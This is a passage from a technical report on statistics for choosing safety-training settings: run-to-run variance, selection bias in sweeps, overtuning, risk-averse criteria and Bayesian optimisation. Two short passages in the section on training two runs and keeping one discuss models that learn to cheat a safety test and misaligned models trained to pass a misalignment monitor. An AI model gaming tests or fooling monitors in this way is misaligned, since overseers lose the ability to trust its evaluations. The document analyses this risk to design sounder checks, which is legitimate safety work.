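Any correction for multiple tests requires deciding which tests belong together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method separately within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses no correction, although it covers many traits that one model might pass on to another through training data. It makes claims about whether transmission occurs broadly, and warns readers not to treat a clear result for one trait as a separate finding. This reasoning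 doesn't help a developer running a sweep, because the developer wants to single out one setting.

### When the final run can happen only once

A developer who trains a very large model usually can't repeat the run at all. Smaller runs can show which settings often fail and roughly how far scores scatter at that size. They can't predict one further run precisely, even at the same size. Given *n* normally distributed scores, the 95% range for the next one is

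mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* is 4.3 for three runs and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. The three scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos predict a fourth between 52 and 96. With unlimited small runs and a standard deviation of 4.4, the range would still be 8.6 points either side of the mean, because the final run brings its own deviation. The large model may also scatter more or less than the small ones. A developer should therefore use the small runs to choose the setting and test the finished model itself before relying on it.

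If the final run includes pretraining, the small runs need to repeat pretraining as well as safety training. Chang and colleagues found that the standard error of a dataset's estimated average jailbreak rate is 2.43 points with two base models and one post-training seed for each. It is 2.93 points with one base model and four post-training seeds, even though this produces twice as many finished models.

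Some researchers repeat only the baseline and use its scatter to judge settings they ran once. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports several variants of reinforcement learning, few of them at full scale. It uses two baseline seeds to set a smallest detectable difference of about 3 points, and bases no claim on a smaller difference. This is better than ignoring training variance, but two runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

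Checkpoints saved during one run all share that run's deviation *u*, so averaging them improves the estimate for that run but not for the setting. Suppose late checkpoints vary by 1 point within a run, while runs vary by 4.4 points. A developer trains one run under each of two equally good settings and compares ten checkpoints from each as if they were independent. The calculated standard error of the difference is 0.45 points, but the two runs typically differ by several points, so the test finds a significant difference about 88% of the time.

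Verma excludes variation between checkpoints when calculating how many seeds an experiment needs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* averages each run's checkpoints before comparing runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) keeps the checkpoints separate but treats those from the same run as repeated measurements of that run.

Larger models tend to get fewer repeat runs. In the same paper, models trained on narrow subjects have three to five seeds per size up to 64 million weights, and one to three at 163 and 431 million. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes independent seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale, and cites two 2026 studies that trained models of 1 to 8 billion weights only once per method. Its own main comparisons use three seeds at up to 3.1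 billion weights. In one configuration with 1.3 billion weights, training broke down for one of the three seeds, which a single run would probably have missed.

These research comparisons don't show how often the largest developers repeat safety training before a release. Kirouane and Petrocheilos work for a smaller developer, and their August 2026 report on five released models includes repeated training runs for one configuration of one model family. They applied the resulting 7.7-point range to the other families, and they describe this as an assumption.

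## Why does the best score in a sweep overstate the setting?

In a sweep with one run per setting, each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest score is usually too high because a lucky run is more likely to come first. This is called *selection bias*. The experiments described here show how the bias arises, but they used image classifiers, tabular data, small text models and simulated control tasks, so its size could be different in language-model safety.

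### Twenty equally good settings

Suppose that 20 penalty weights all have a true mean safety score of 80, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the standing example. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score in the sweep will be about 80 + 1.87 × 4.4, or 88.2. Further runs of the same setting will average 80, so the apparent 8-point improvement is due to chance. The overstatement grows with the number of settings, from 5.1 points with five to 11.0 with 100.

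In practice some settings really are better. In the standing example, their true means have a standard deviation of 3 points. The lead of one setting over the average of the sweep then has a real part, with a variance of 3² = 9, and a chance part, with a variance of 4.4²/*n* = 19.36/*n* when each setting has *n* runs. If both parts follow normal distributions, the share of an observed lead that survives on average is the real part's share of the variance:

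share = 9/(9 + 19.36/*n*)

| Runs per setting | Share that survives | What remains of an 8-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 58% | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 70% | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 82% | 6.6 points |

The same shares apply to a setting's lead over another setting with the same number of runs. These shares are averages. After one run, the true lead still has a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the corrected lead, so a setting that scored 8 points above average has a 15% chance of being worse than average.

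The correction needs no adjustment for the number of settings, because a larger sweep already produces a larger lead to shrink. With 20 settings and one run each, the winner scores on average 9.9 points above the mean of the sweep, but its true score is on average 3.2 points above the mean. The best of the 20 settings has a true score about 5.6 points above the mean, so even one run per setting achieves more than half of the possible gain.

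The formula also requires the spread between settings, which a developer rarely knows but can estimate by subtracting the run-to-run variance from the variance of the scores in the sweep. If 20 single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the estimated variance between settings is 28.4 − 19.4 = 9. This estimate is rough because it uses only 20 scores, and the 95% interval for the surviving share runs from 0 to 68%.

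Another assumption is that scores vary equally at all settings. A setting with more variable scores is more likely to win by luck. A run scores at least 8 points above its setting's mean 3.5% of the time when the standard deviation is 4.4 points, and 18% of the time when it is twice as large. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) trained a small network with ten seeds at each learning rate. Performance rose with the learning rate up to a range in which some runs did well and others failed. A sweep with one seed can pick a rate from this range, even though a slightly lower rate performs as well and is stable.

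### A wrong choice and a wrong number

Selection can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check. One is that the developer may have picked a setting because its run had a lucky seed. Rerunning the setting with new seeds will reveal this.

The setting may instead have scored well because it suits the particular validation prompts. If most of them concern weapons and few concern fraud, a setting that handles weapons well has an advantage under every seed. More runs scored on the same prompts will only seem to confirm that the setting is better, so the developer needs new prompts.

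Finally, the developer may have picked the right setting but reported its winning score from the sweep, which is too high.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the wrong number from the wrong choice. They follow the *incumbent*, the setting with the best validation score so far, and define

meta-overfitting = true error of the incumbent − its validation error

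overtuning = true error of the incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent so far

Suppose three successive incumbents have validation errors of 20%, 17% and 15%, and true errors of 21%, 18% and 19%. The final incumbent's true error is 4 points above its validation error (meta-overfitting) and 1 point above the lowest true error among the incumbents (overtuning). Tuning first improved the true error by 3 points and then lost a third of that gain, so the *relative overtuning* is 0.33. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse setting than the one it started from.

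Schneider and colleagues consider meta-overfitting less important because a search uses validation errors only to rank settings. That is reasonable for choosing a setting, but the error in the score matters when a developer publishes it or compares it with a safety limit, which an unsafe candidate can pass by luck.

### When more tuning makes the choice worse

Schneider and colleagues measured how often overtuning occurs by reanalysing seven public collections of tuning results, mostly from tabular data and fairly small networks. Each collection contained validation scores and scores on separate test data. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% ended with a setting worse than the first or default one.

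These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent improved the test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of those searches may also have ended below their starting point, so the share of all searches that did so could be higher or lower than 10%. Overtuning also varied a lot between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

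The researchers looked for causes in one collection of 14,400 searches, each of which tried 500 random settings on a two-class task. The odds of overtuning rose over roughly the first three quarters of a search and then levelled off. With 5,000 training examples instead of 500, the odds were about half as high. They were also about 40% lower when each setting's score was averaged over 25 models trained on different splits of the data, rather than taken from one model and one split. This averaging required 25 times as many training runs per setting.

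A search can exaggerate the winner's score more and still choose a better setting. Searches normally score every setting on the same validation data. When the researchers instead drew one new split for each setting and used a ranking-based accuracy measure, the winner's score was more exaggerated, but the chosen setting did better on test data. A new split adds noise to each comparison, but it also keeps the search from adapting to the peculiarities of one validation set. Across all the scoring methods combined, new splits slightly increased overtuning, so they are not a general remedy.

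### Settings that fail on new seeds

Reinforcement learning gives more extreme examples. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tuned standard algorithms on simple control tasks, then trained the chosen settings with new seeds. In Acrobot, the model must swing a two-part pendulum up to a certain height. Lower scores are better, and an attempt that never succeeds scores 500. The table compares random search with DEHB, a method that tries many settings in short runs and trains only the promising ones in full.

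| Seeds per setting while tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one tuning seed, DEHB looked better than random search, but its settings did much worse on new seeds. Luck could explain this. If every run either scores about 71 or fails completely, an average of 341 means that about 37% of new runs succeed, and a search can easily get one success from such a setting.

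Luck is a poor explanation for the result with five tuning seeds. An average of 465 would mean only about 8% of new runs succeed, so five successes out of five would be almost impossible, even for the best of many settings. Something else probably differed between tuning and testing.

Random search behaved more as the theory predicts, and with ten tuning seeds the gap disappeared. But on the other task, Pendulum, the settings that random search chose with five seeds did worse on new seeds than those it chose with one, and the results varied widely. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. They also saw single runs of unstable settings beat the best runs of settings that were better on average.

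In a larger experiment on simulated robots and video games, researchers tuned every setting on five seeds and tested the winners on ten new ones. Scores on the two sets of seeds still differed widely. On one game, the setting one method chose did about five times worse on the new seeds. On the robots, random search overfitted to its tuning seeds when its budget grew from 16 full runs to 64.

### Choosing with noisy scores

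Evaluation noise can mislead a sweep even when the trained models stay the same. In federated learning, a model learns from data that remain on many people's devices, and a developer can usually score it on only a small sample of them. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) trained models under 128 random settings on each of four datasets. They then simulated 100 searches, each picking the best-scoring of 16 settings, and checked each winner on all the validation devices. Because the searches reused the same models, bad choices came from the scoring, not from new training runs.

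When only one device did the scoring, the median error of the chosen setting rose by up to 8% on an image dataset and by up to 2% on the others. Scoring with about 100 devices came close to the result of a full evaluation, although on the image dataset that was the entire pool.

The choice of devices also mattered. On the image dataset, some settings made no errors on a few devices but did badly overall. When devices were more likely to score models that did well on them, the search could end with an error rate of 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. A safety test with too few kinds of harmful request could favour a bad setting in the same way.

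Kuo and colleagues then compared four search methods using 1% of the devices and adding random noise to protect privacy. On each dataset, the method that had been best without noise became the worst, and it was always one that drops weak candidates after short training runs. Such a method makes many decisions from noisy scores, so it has more chances to discard a good setting or keep a lucky one.

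### Checking the winner

The most reliable remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and score it on prompts not used in the sweep. In the running example, five new runs give a mean with a standard error of 2.0 points and no selection bias. They increase the compute for a 20-run sweep by a quarter. The average has to exclude the original run because, if all 20 settings were equally good, including it would bias the average by a sixth of that run's excess, or 1.4 points.

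The developer could do five new runs for each of three finalists, 15 in all, and get a second chance to choose well. But choosing the best of the three creates selection bias again, about 1.7 points if they are equally good. Selection bias also returns if the developer is disappointed by the result, goes back to tuning and tests the next winner on the same prompts, because the developer is then using those prompts to choose the setting.

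Holding back prompts also makes the sweep less precise. Using 220 of 440 prompts for tuning raises the standard deviation of a single score from 1.9 to 2.7 points at a failure rate of 20%. Holding back ordinary training data can do more harm. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reserving a separate set for the final selection led to worse models because it left less data for tuning.

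Schmidt and colleagues used new seeds to compare 15 *optimizers*, the rules by which training adjusts the weights. They tried up to 75 settings of each optimizer with one seed, then repeated the best setting with ten seeds. This took up to 85 runs per optimizer, while testing every setting with ten seeds would have taken up to 750. They admit that the procedure sometimes picks a lucky seed, but defend it as realistic because an optimizer that needs ten seeds for tuning would be impractical for most users. The new seeds gave a fairer score for the chosen setting, but could not identify a better setting that had scored lower in the sweep. Some tuned optimizers scored below their default settings.

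Schmidt and colleagues also repeated the entire tuning process for two optimizers with new seeds. This sometimes led to different settings, and rankings on individual tasks changed. Repeating a sweep doubles the compute required, but it directly shows how much the choice of setting depends on chance.

Reporting the whole sweep requires no extra training runs. Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to state the tuning seeds, the test seeds and the exact rule for choosing a setting. A list of every score, including those of collapsed runs, also lets readers estimate the spread between settings. Without that list, readers can't tell whether a score of 88 was the best of two attempts or of 100.

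Shrinking the estimates takes just as little compute, but relies on the assumptions behind the formula. If every setting has the same number of runs, shrinking reduces the estimated differences between settings without changing their order. If the number of runs varies, it can change which setting comes first. For example, a setting that scores 8 points above the average after one run has a corrected lead of 2.5 points, while one that scores 5 points above the average over five runs has a corrected lead of 3.5 points and is the better choice.

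### When a lucky checkpoint is a good one

Luck matters less to a developer who releases the winning checkpoint itself, because that model keeps a lucky *u*, though not a lucky *e*. Suppose the 4.4 points in the standing example include evaluation noise with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A checkpoint that leads by 8 points then keeps about 7 on average when the developer tests it on new prompts, while a new run with the same setting keeps only 2.5 on average.

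How much of a high-scoring run's advantage carries over to new data depends on the training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but he estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21. The top 15% of runs on the validation data were just 0.09 points better than average on the test data. The larger model's fine-tuning was unstable, and its standard deviations were 2.24 points for test accuracy and an estimated 2.08 for true accuracy, so most of a high-scoring run's advantage was real.

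*Certified robustness*, a measure closer to safety, is the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten image classifiers on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. At one size of change, the digit classifiers had an average certified robustness of 54% with a standard deviation of 29 points, although their accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points.

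Le and Cao then split the 100 test images in half and compared each model's results on the two halves. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every size of change, so a model that did well on one half almost always did well on the other. For the Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so about a third of a model's lead on one half would carry over to the other. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

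Le and Cao say that picking the seed with the best certified robustness is unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. This is a good argument against using the best seed's result to promote a training method, but a weaker one against releasing one particular digit classifier, since that classifier's advantage did carry over to other images.

A lucky checkpoint is still good if it keeps its advantage in a fresh evaluation. That evaluation requires no further training, only new prompts and, for jailbreaks, a new search for attacks, because the strongest attack often differs between runs.

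## What should count as the best setting when runs differ?

A setting whose runs vary widely can be an advantage for a developer who trains several models and releases only the best, but it is a risk for one who can do only one run. Comparing settings therefore requires a criterion that turns each setting's spread of results into one number. The experiments on such criteria come from reinforcement learning and general machine learning, not from language-model safety.

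### Two settings and seven criteria

Suppose nine out of ten runs of setting A produce a model that fails on 4% of harmful requests, and the tenth produces one that fails on 40%. Every run of setting B produces a model that fails on 8%. These numbers are invented and leave out evaluation noise, but the penalty experiment with Qwen3.5-4B showed that runs of one recipe can end in states this different.

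| Criterion | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.6% | 8% | A |
| Median | 4% | 8% | A |
| Mean and variance (weight 0.1) | 19.3 | 8 | B |
| 95th percentile | 40% | 8% | B |
| Average over the worst tenth of runs | 40% | 8% | B |
| Worst case | 40% | 8% | B |
| Expected best of two runs | 4.4% | 8% | A |

Researchers usually define these criteria for scores where higher is better. One criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and the other uses a low quantile, such as the score that only 5% of runs fall below. For failure rates, where lower is better, the first criterion adds the multiple of the variance and the second uses a high quantile.

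### The average run and the typical run

The mean is *risk-neutral*, because a very bad run counts only in proportion to its failures. It suits a developer who will train and release many models, if the harm depends on the total number of failures. If each release handles the same number of harmful requests, A would produce 5% fewer failures than B over many releases.

However, this advantage is almost impossible to measure. A's failure rate has a standard deviation of 10.8 points between runs, so detecting a difference of 0.4 points with 90% power would take about 7,700 runs of A. In 26% of experiments with ten runs of A, at least two runs would be bad, which would give A the higher average failure rate.

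The choice also depends on how often A's runs are bad. B has the lower mean if more than 11% of them are, and the share of bad runs may change with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier findings that language models of the same size either reliably solve certain tasks or fail completely, depending on the seed, and that larger models succeed more often. If safety failures also depend on size, tests on small models could lead to choosing the wrong setting.

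The mean score may not describe any model the setting produces. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of one algorithm on a simple driving task. The mean score was about −425, but most runs scored about −450 and some about −250. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) treats such results as a mixture of successful and failing runs and analyses the chance of success separately from the performance of the successful runs.

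The median describes a typical run and takes few runs to estimate. With ten runs of A, the estimate would be wrong only if at least five were bad, which happens in about 0.2% of experiments. But the median would favour A even if the bad runs failed on every request, or if 40% of runs were bad.

### Penalising variation

A developer who wants consistent results can penalise the variance:

mean failure rate + weight × variance

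*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) defends this approach for manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want a single risk parameter they can interpret. According to the paper, penalising variance reduces the overall spread, while some other measures focus on extreme results.

The weight has no meaning without the units of the score. In percentage points, A has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 36², or 116.6, so a weight of 0.1 gives A 7.6 + 11.7 = 19.3 against 8 for B, and the developer chooses B. If the developer writes the same rates as fractions, A gets 0.076 + 0.1 × 0.0117 = 0.077 and B gets 0.08, so the developer chooses A. The choice changes because multiplying all scores by *c* multiplies the mean by *c* but the variance by *c*², as *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) explains.

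Using the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem. So does the *Gini deviation*, which *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) proposes for reinforcement learning. It is half the average difference between two randomly chosen results, or 3.2 points for A. Both measures scale the same way as the mean, so the choice of setting doesn't depend on the units.

A penalty on variance also counts against unusually good runs. Suppose that setting C has the same 8% failure rate as B in nine runs out of ten and no failures in the tenth. C is never worse than B, but with failure rates measured in percentage points, giving variance a weight above 0.14 favours B.

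Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, use the mean-variance rule in a search method. They acknowledge that the rule depends on the scale of the scores and doesn't directly target extreme results or the probability of failure. They also think the ten or fewer seeds per setting in earlier datasets may be too few to estimate how variance changes between settings. For each task in their own dataset, they trained 512 settings with 50 seeds each, or 25,600 runs, far more than a developer could run for most language models.

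Another measure of spread is the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) prefer it because scores during training often cluster around two levels, which makes the standard deviation misleading. But both of A's quartiles are 4%, so its interquartile range is zero, the same as B's. Chan and colleagues recommend a separate measure for the worst runs.

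### The worst runs

The measure they chose is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance. For a score *X* where higher is better,

CVaR = average of *X*, given that *X* ≤ the *α*-quantile

With *α* = 10%, this is the average over the worst tenth of runs. Chan and colleagues used it, along with their other reliability measures, to compare several algorithms on simulated robots and 60 video games, applying it to final scores across runs. The algorithm with the best median was not always the most reliable.

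The share *α* sets how cautious the criterion is. A very small share approaches the worst case, and a share of 100% gives the mean. A's average failure rate is 22% over the worst fifth of runs and 11.2% over the worst half. B has the lower average for every share below 90%.

A quantile alone is less informative. A's 95th percentile is 40%, but its 80th percentile is 4% and would stay at 4% even if the bad runs failed on every request. A quantile does give the failure rate the developer can expect to stay below in, say, 95% of runs. That may be enough if all models above a certain rate are equally unacceptable.

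All tail measures need many runs. With ten runs of A, there is a 35% chance of seeing no bad run, and every criterion then favours A. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, the worst tenth is only about three models, so averaging them gives an imprecise estimate.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a navigation task on which about 5% of runs did very badly. A set of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, making the algorithm look better and more consistent than it was. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation, and 30 were enough to estimate the mean accurately.

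The scoring can also hide bad runs. In the same paper, ending each attempt after 200 steps instead of 10,000 limited how badly a run could score, so the algorithm looked better and much less variable. A safety test that counts every harmful answer equally has a similar effect, because it can't distinguish a run with mildly harmful answers from one with dangerous answers.

The most cautious criterion is to choose the setting whose worst run is least harmful, which makes sense when one bad model could cause irreversible harm. But another run could always be worse than the worst one observed. In the fine-tuning experiment by Fraser and colleagues, for example, a sixth run would have had a one-in-six chance of being more harmful than any of the first five. Comparing the worst runs of two settings is therefore fair only if both have the same number of runs.

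### Training two runs and keeping one

With A, the developer can avoid most bad models by training two and discarding the worse one. The chance that both are bad is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected failure rate falls to 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 40%, or 4.4%. The average over the worst tenth of *selected* models is 7.6%, because one in ten models in that group is bad. This is below B's 8%, so A is now better even by this cautious criterion, though it requires twice as much training.

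Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a general formula for the expected best of *n* runs:

expected best = sum over scores *v* of *v* × (P(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(score < *v*)ⁿ)

With one run, the expected best result equals the mean. The best choice can depend on the number of runs, *n*. If a fifth of A's runs were bad, its expected failure rate would be 11.2% with one run, but 5.4% with the better of two. Dodge and colleagues tuned two text classifiers and found that a simple statistical model did better when they could try up to about ten settings, while a neural network did better with more.

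The expected best is hard to estimate from a few runs. If ten runs of A include one bad one, every pair of different runs has at least one good run, so averaging the better result from each pair gives 4.0% instead of the true 4.4%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many such experiments, but its estimates vary a lot. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one had the highest variance.

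More runs may also mean shorter runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), which compares strategies for evolutionary search with language models, uses 40 seeds per strategy to calculate the expected best score for different numbers and lengths of runs. The best way to split a fixed total budget depended on the strategy and the task, and the best run length was often well short of the full 200 iterations.

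All these calculations assume that the developer can tell which run is better. If the safety test gives some bad runs the same score as good ones, the developer has to choose between them at random. If it gives those bad runs higher scores, the developer always picks them over the good ones. This could happen when a model learns to cheat on the test.

| Bad runs that the test misses | Chance of keeping a bad model if missed runs look equally good | Chance if missed runs look better |
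|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% |

If the bad runs that the test misses look as good as the good runs, A has a lower mean than B no matter what share the test misses. If they look better than the good runs, the second run no longer helps when the test misses 50% of bad runs, and A's mean exceeds B's when it misses more than 56%.

The average over the worst tenth is far more sensitive to bad runs that the test misses. Even when missed runs look equally good, this criterion favours A after two runs only if the test misses no more than about 1% of bad runs. The limit rises to about 9% with three runs, but more runs cannot raise it above about 10%. If the test misses more than that, only a better test would help.

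The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar argument for a less favourable case. In its example, only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards models that fail and retrains until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, the chance would probably stay near 10%, according to the post, because training could teach a misaligned model to pass. This suggests using a different test to choose between runs if the penalty already relies on a monitor.

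The post concedes that a weak test achieves little. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A commenter objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together. The outcomes of A's runs are linked in a similar way if nobody knows its true share of bad runs. If that share is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, both runs will be bad in 2% of cases, compared with 1% if the share were known to be 10%.

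### Is the seed part of the setting?

Training several runs with different seeds and keeping the best treats the seed as something to tune. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, considers this a safe way to select a model. He objects to comparing methods by training each under one setting with several seeds. He argues that most of these runs are poor examples of the best models a method can produce, and that runs differing only in their seed are "a small biased slice" of all the models it can produce.

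In the first case, Bethard recommends tuning the seed for both methods, then using the bootstrap on the test questions to compare the best models. In the second, he recommends varying all the hyperparameters. Of the 85 language-processing papers he reviewed, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed. Another 24 used one fixed seed, which he also considers risky, and 12 used seeds to select a model.

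*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) supports his concern about the slice. When researchers try only a few settings, the choice of settings can affect the results more than the seeds do, and adding seeds doesn't fix this. According to the paper, researchers still need repeated seeds to measure uncertainty between runs.

Bethard's objection is much weaker when a developer compares two particular penalty weights with every other setting fixed. The developer then wants to know how runs vary at each weight, which can be measured by training with new seeds. Changing the learning rate as well would show how the weights compare across learning rates, which is a broader question.

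His method for comparing the best models also has limits. The bootstrap over test questions shows how precisely the test measured two finished models, but not whether the winning method would win again with new training runs. The result also depends on how many seeds each method gets, because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) takes a stricter view and warns that tuning the seed makes overfitting worse. In one experiment, researchers used a single problem to tune a program that solves logic problems. With one fixed seed, the program's training result improved quickly, but the improvement did not carry over to new seeds. Such a program normally gets a new seed for each use, so a lucky seed has no lasting value, whereas a trained neural network keeps the weights that a lucky seed helped produce. The two positions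 are therefore compatible if Bethard's applies to choosing a finished model and the stricter one applies to choosing a recipe for future runs.

### Bad luck and unfamiliar prompts

The criteria so far all compare runs on one kind of test. A setting can be reliable across runs and still fail when the prompts change. Suppose every model trained with B fails on 30% of harmful requests in a language the test doesn't cover. B's measured failure rate would still be 8% in every run, and none of the seven criteria would reveal the problem. Finding it requires testing the models on different prompts, since more seeds would only repeat the same test.

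But runs that look the same on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs, changing only the seed. He estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on images like those in training, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. If safety training behaves similarly, a setting could look as consistent as B on ordinary requests even though its runs differ widely on unusual ones.

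A developer can combine both concerns by testing each run on several kinds of prompt, but the order of the calculation matters. Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, and each run fails on 20% of one kind, determined by chance, and none of the other. Averaging over runs first gives a failure rate of 10% for each kind. Taking each run's worse result first gives 20%, which is the rate users of any single released model would face on its weaker kind of prompt.

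## How do information criteria choose the next run?

An ordinary sweep fixes its list of settings before training starts, so early scores can't influence later settings. *Bayesian optimisation* uses all the scores so far to pick the next setting after each run or small batch of runs. Its methods come from general optimisation, and researchers have tested them mainly on mathematical functions and engineering problems. The tests on language models described below do not concern safety.

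### The search loop

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the standard procedure. The developer trains models under a few settings spread over the range of interest, often chosen at random, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a *surrogate model*, which predicts the true mean score of every setting and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.
2. Compute an *acquisition criterion* for each candidate setting, a number that expresses how useful the next run of that setting would be.
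3. Train a model under the setting with the highest value and score it.
4. Add the new score to the data.

When the budget runs out, the developer chooses the setting with the highest predicted mean, because choosing the highest single score would bring back the selection bias of an ordinary sweep.

The procedure suits problems with up to about 20 hyperparameters and at most a few hundred runs. Choosing each setting takes some computing, but usually very little compared with a training run.

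### A surrogate that allows for noise

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It starts from the assumption that the true means of all settings follow a joint normal distribution, in which similar settings have strongly correlated means. A function called the *kernel* gives the covariance between two settings *x* and *x*′. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *v* × exp(−*α*(*x* − *x*′)²)

where *v* is the variance of the true means between settings and *α* controls how fast the correlation falls with distance. After *n* runs with scores **y**, the prediction for the true mean at *x* is a normal distribution with

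mean = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + **N**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

variance = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + **N**)⁻¹**k**

Here *m* is the average score expected before any run, **k** lists the covariances between *x* and the settings already tried, and **K** holds the covariances among those settings. The noise term **N** is a matrix with each score's noise variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In the standing example, the standard deviation is 3 points for true means across settings and 4.4 points for repeated runs of the same setting. Suppose the expected average is 80 and the first run scores 88. The surrogate shrinks this lead, as the correction for a sweep's winner does, and predicts 82.5 for that setting, with a standard deviation of 2.5. It also raises its predictions for similar settings. For a neighbouring penalty weight whose true mean has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the first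 setting, it predicts 82.0, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

Most work on Bayesian optimisation assumes the same noise variance everywhere, but the formulas allow a different value for each score. If setting *i* has *n*ᵢ runs and a run-to-run variance of *σ*ᵢ², the entry in **N** for its average score is *σ*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ. With a standard deviation of 8.8 points instead of 4.4, the score of 88 would raise the prediction only to 80.8.

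These variances have to include training variance. If the developer entered only the evaluation noise, such as 1.9 points for a test with 440 prompts, the surrogate would predict 85.7 for the first setting and treat most of a lucky run's gain as a real improvement.

### Why the best observed score is a poor target

*Expected improvement* is the most widely used acquisition criterion. It is the average amount by which a candidate's true mean *f*(*x*) exceeds the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero:

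EI(*x*) = E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − best)] = (*μ* − best) × Φ(*z*) + *s* × φ(*z*)

where *μ* and *s* are the predicted mean and its standard deviation, *z* = (*μ* − best)/*s*, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below *z*. The criterion is high for settings that look good and for settings about which little is known.

The best observed score equals the incumbent's true mean when there is no noise, but with noise it is probably too high, which changes the order of the candidates. Suppose one candidate has a predicted mean of 82 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has a predicted mean of 79 with a standard deviation of 3. Measured against the incumbent's probable true mean of 82.5, the first has an expected improvement of 0.38 and the second 0.18. Measured against the observed score of 88, both expected improvements are tiny, but the second is about 100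 times the first. One lucky run can therefore send the search towards uncertain settings with poor predictions until another run scores higher.

One fix is to replace the best score with the highest predicted mean. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) found in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* that this often made the search cluster its runs around settings that already looked good and explore too little. It also treats the true mean of the current best setting as known.

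Letham and colleagues average over that uncertainty instead. Their *noisy expected improvement* is

NEI(*x*) = average of EI(*x* | *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) over plausible true means *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ

To compute it, a program draws one possible set of true means for the settings already tried, given their scores and the noise. It finds the best setting in that draw, called the incumbent, refits the surrogate as if the drawn values were exact, and calculates ordinary expected improvement. It repeats this for other draws and averages the results. The incumbent can differ between draws. If two tried settings have independent predictions of 82.5 and 81.5, each with a standard deviation of 2.5, the second has the higher true mean in 39% of draws. The higher of the two true means averages 83.5 across draws, which is above either prediction but well below a lucky score of 88.

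The same calculation can include runs that are still training by sampling possible results for them too. This helps a developer who trains several models in parallel.

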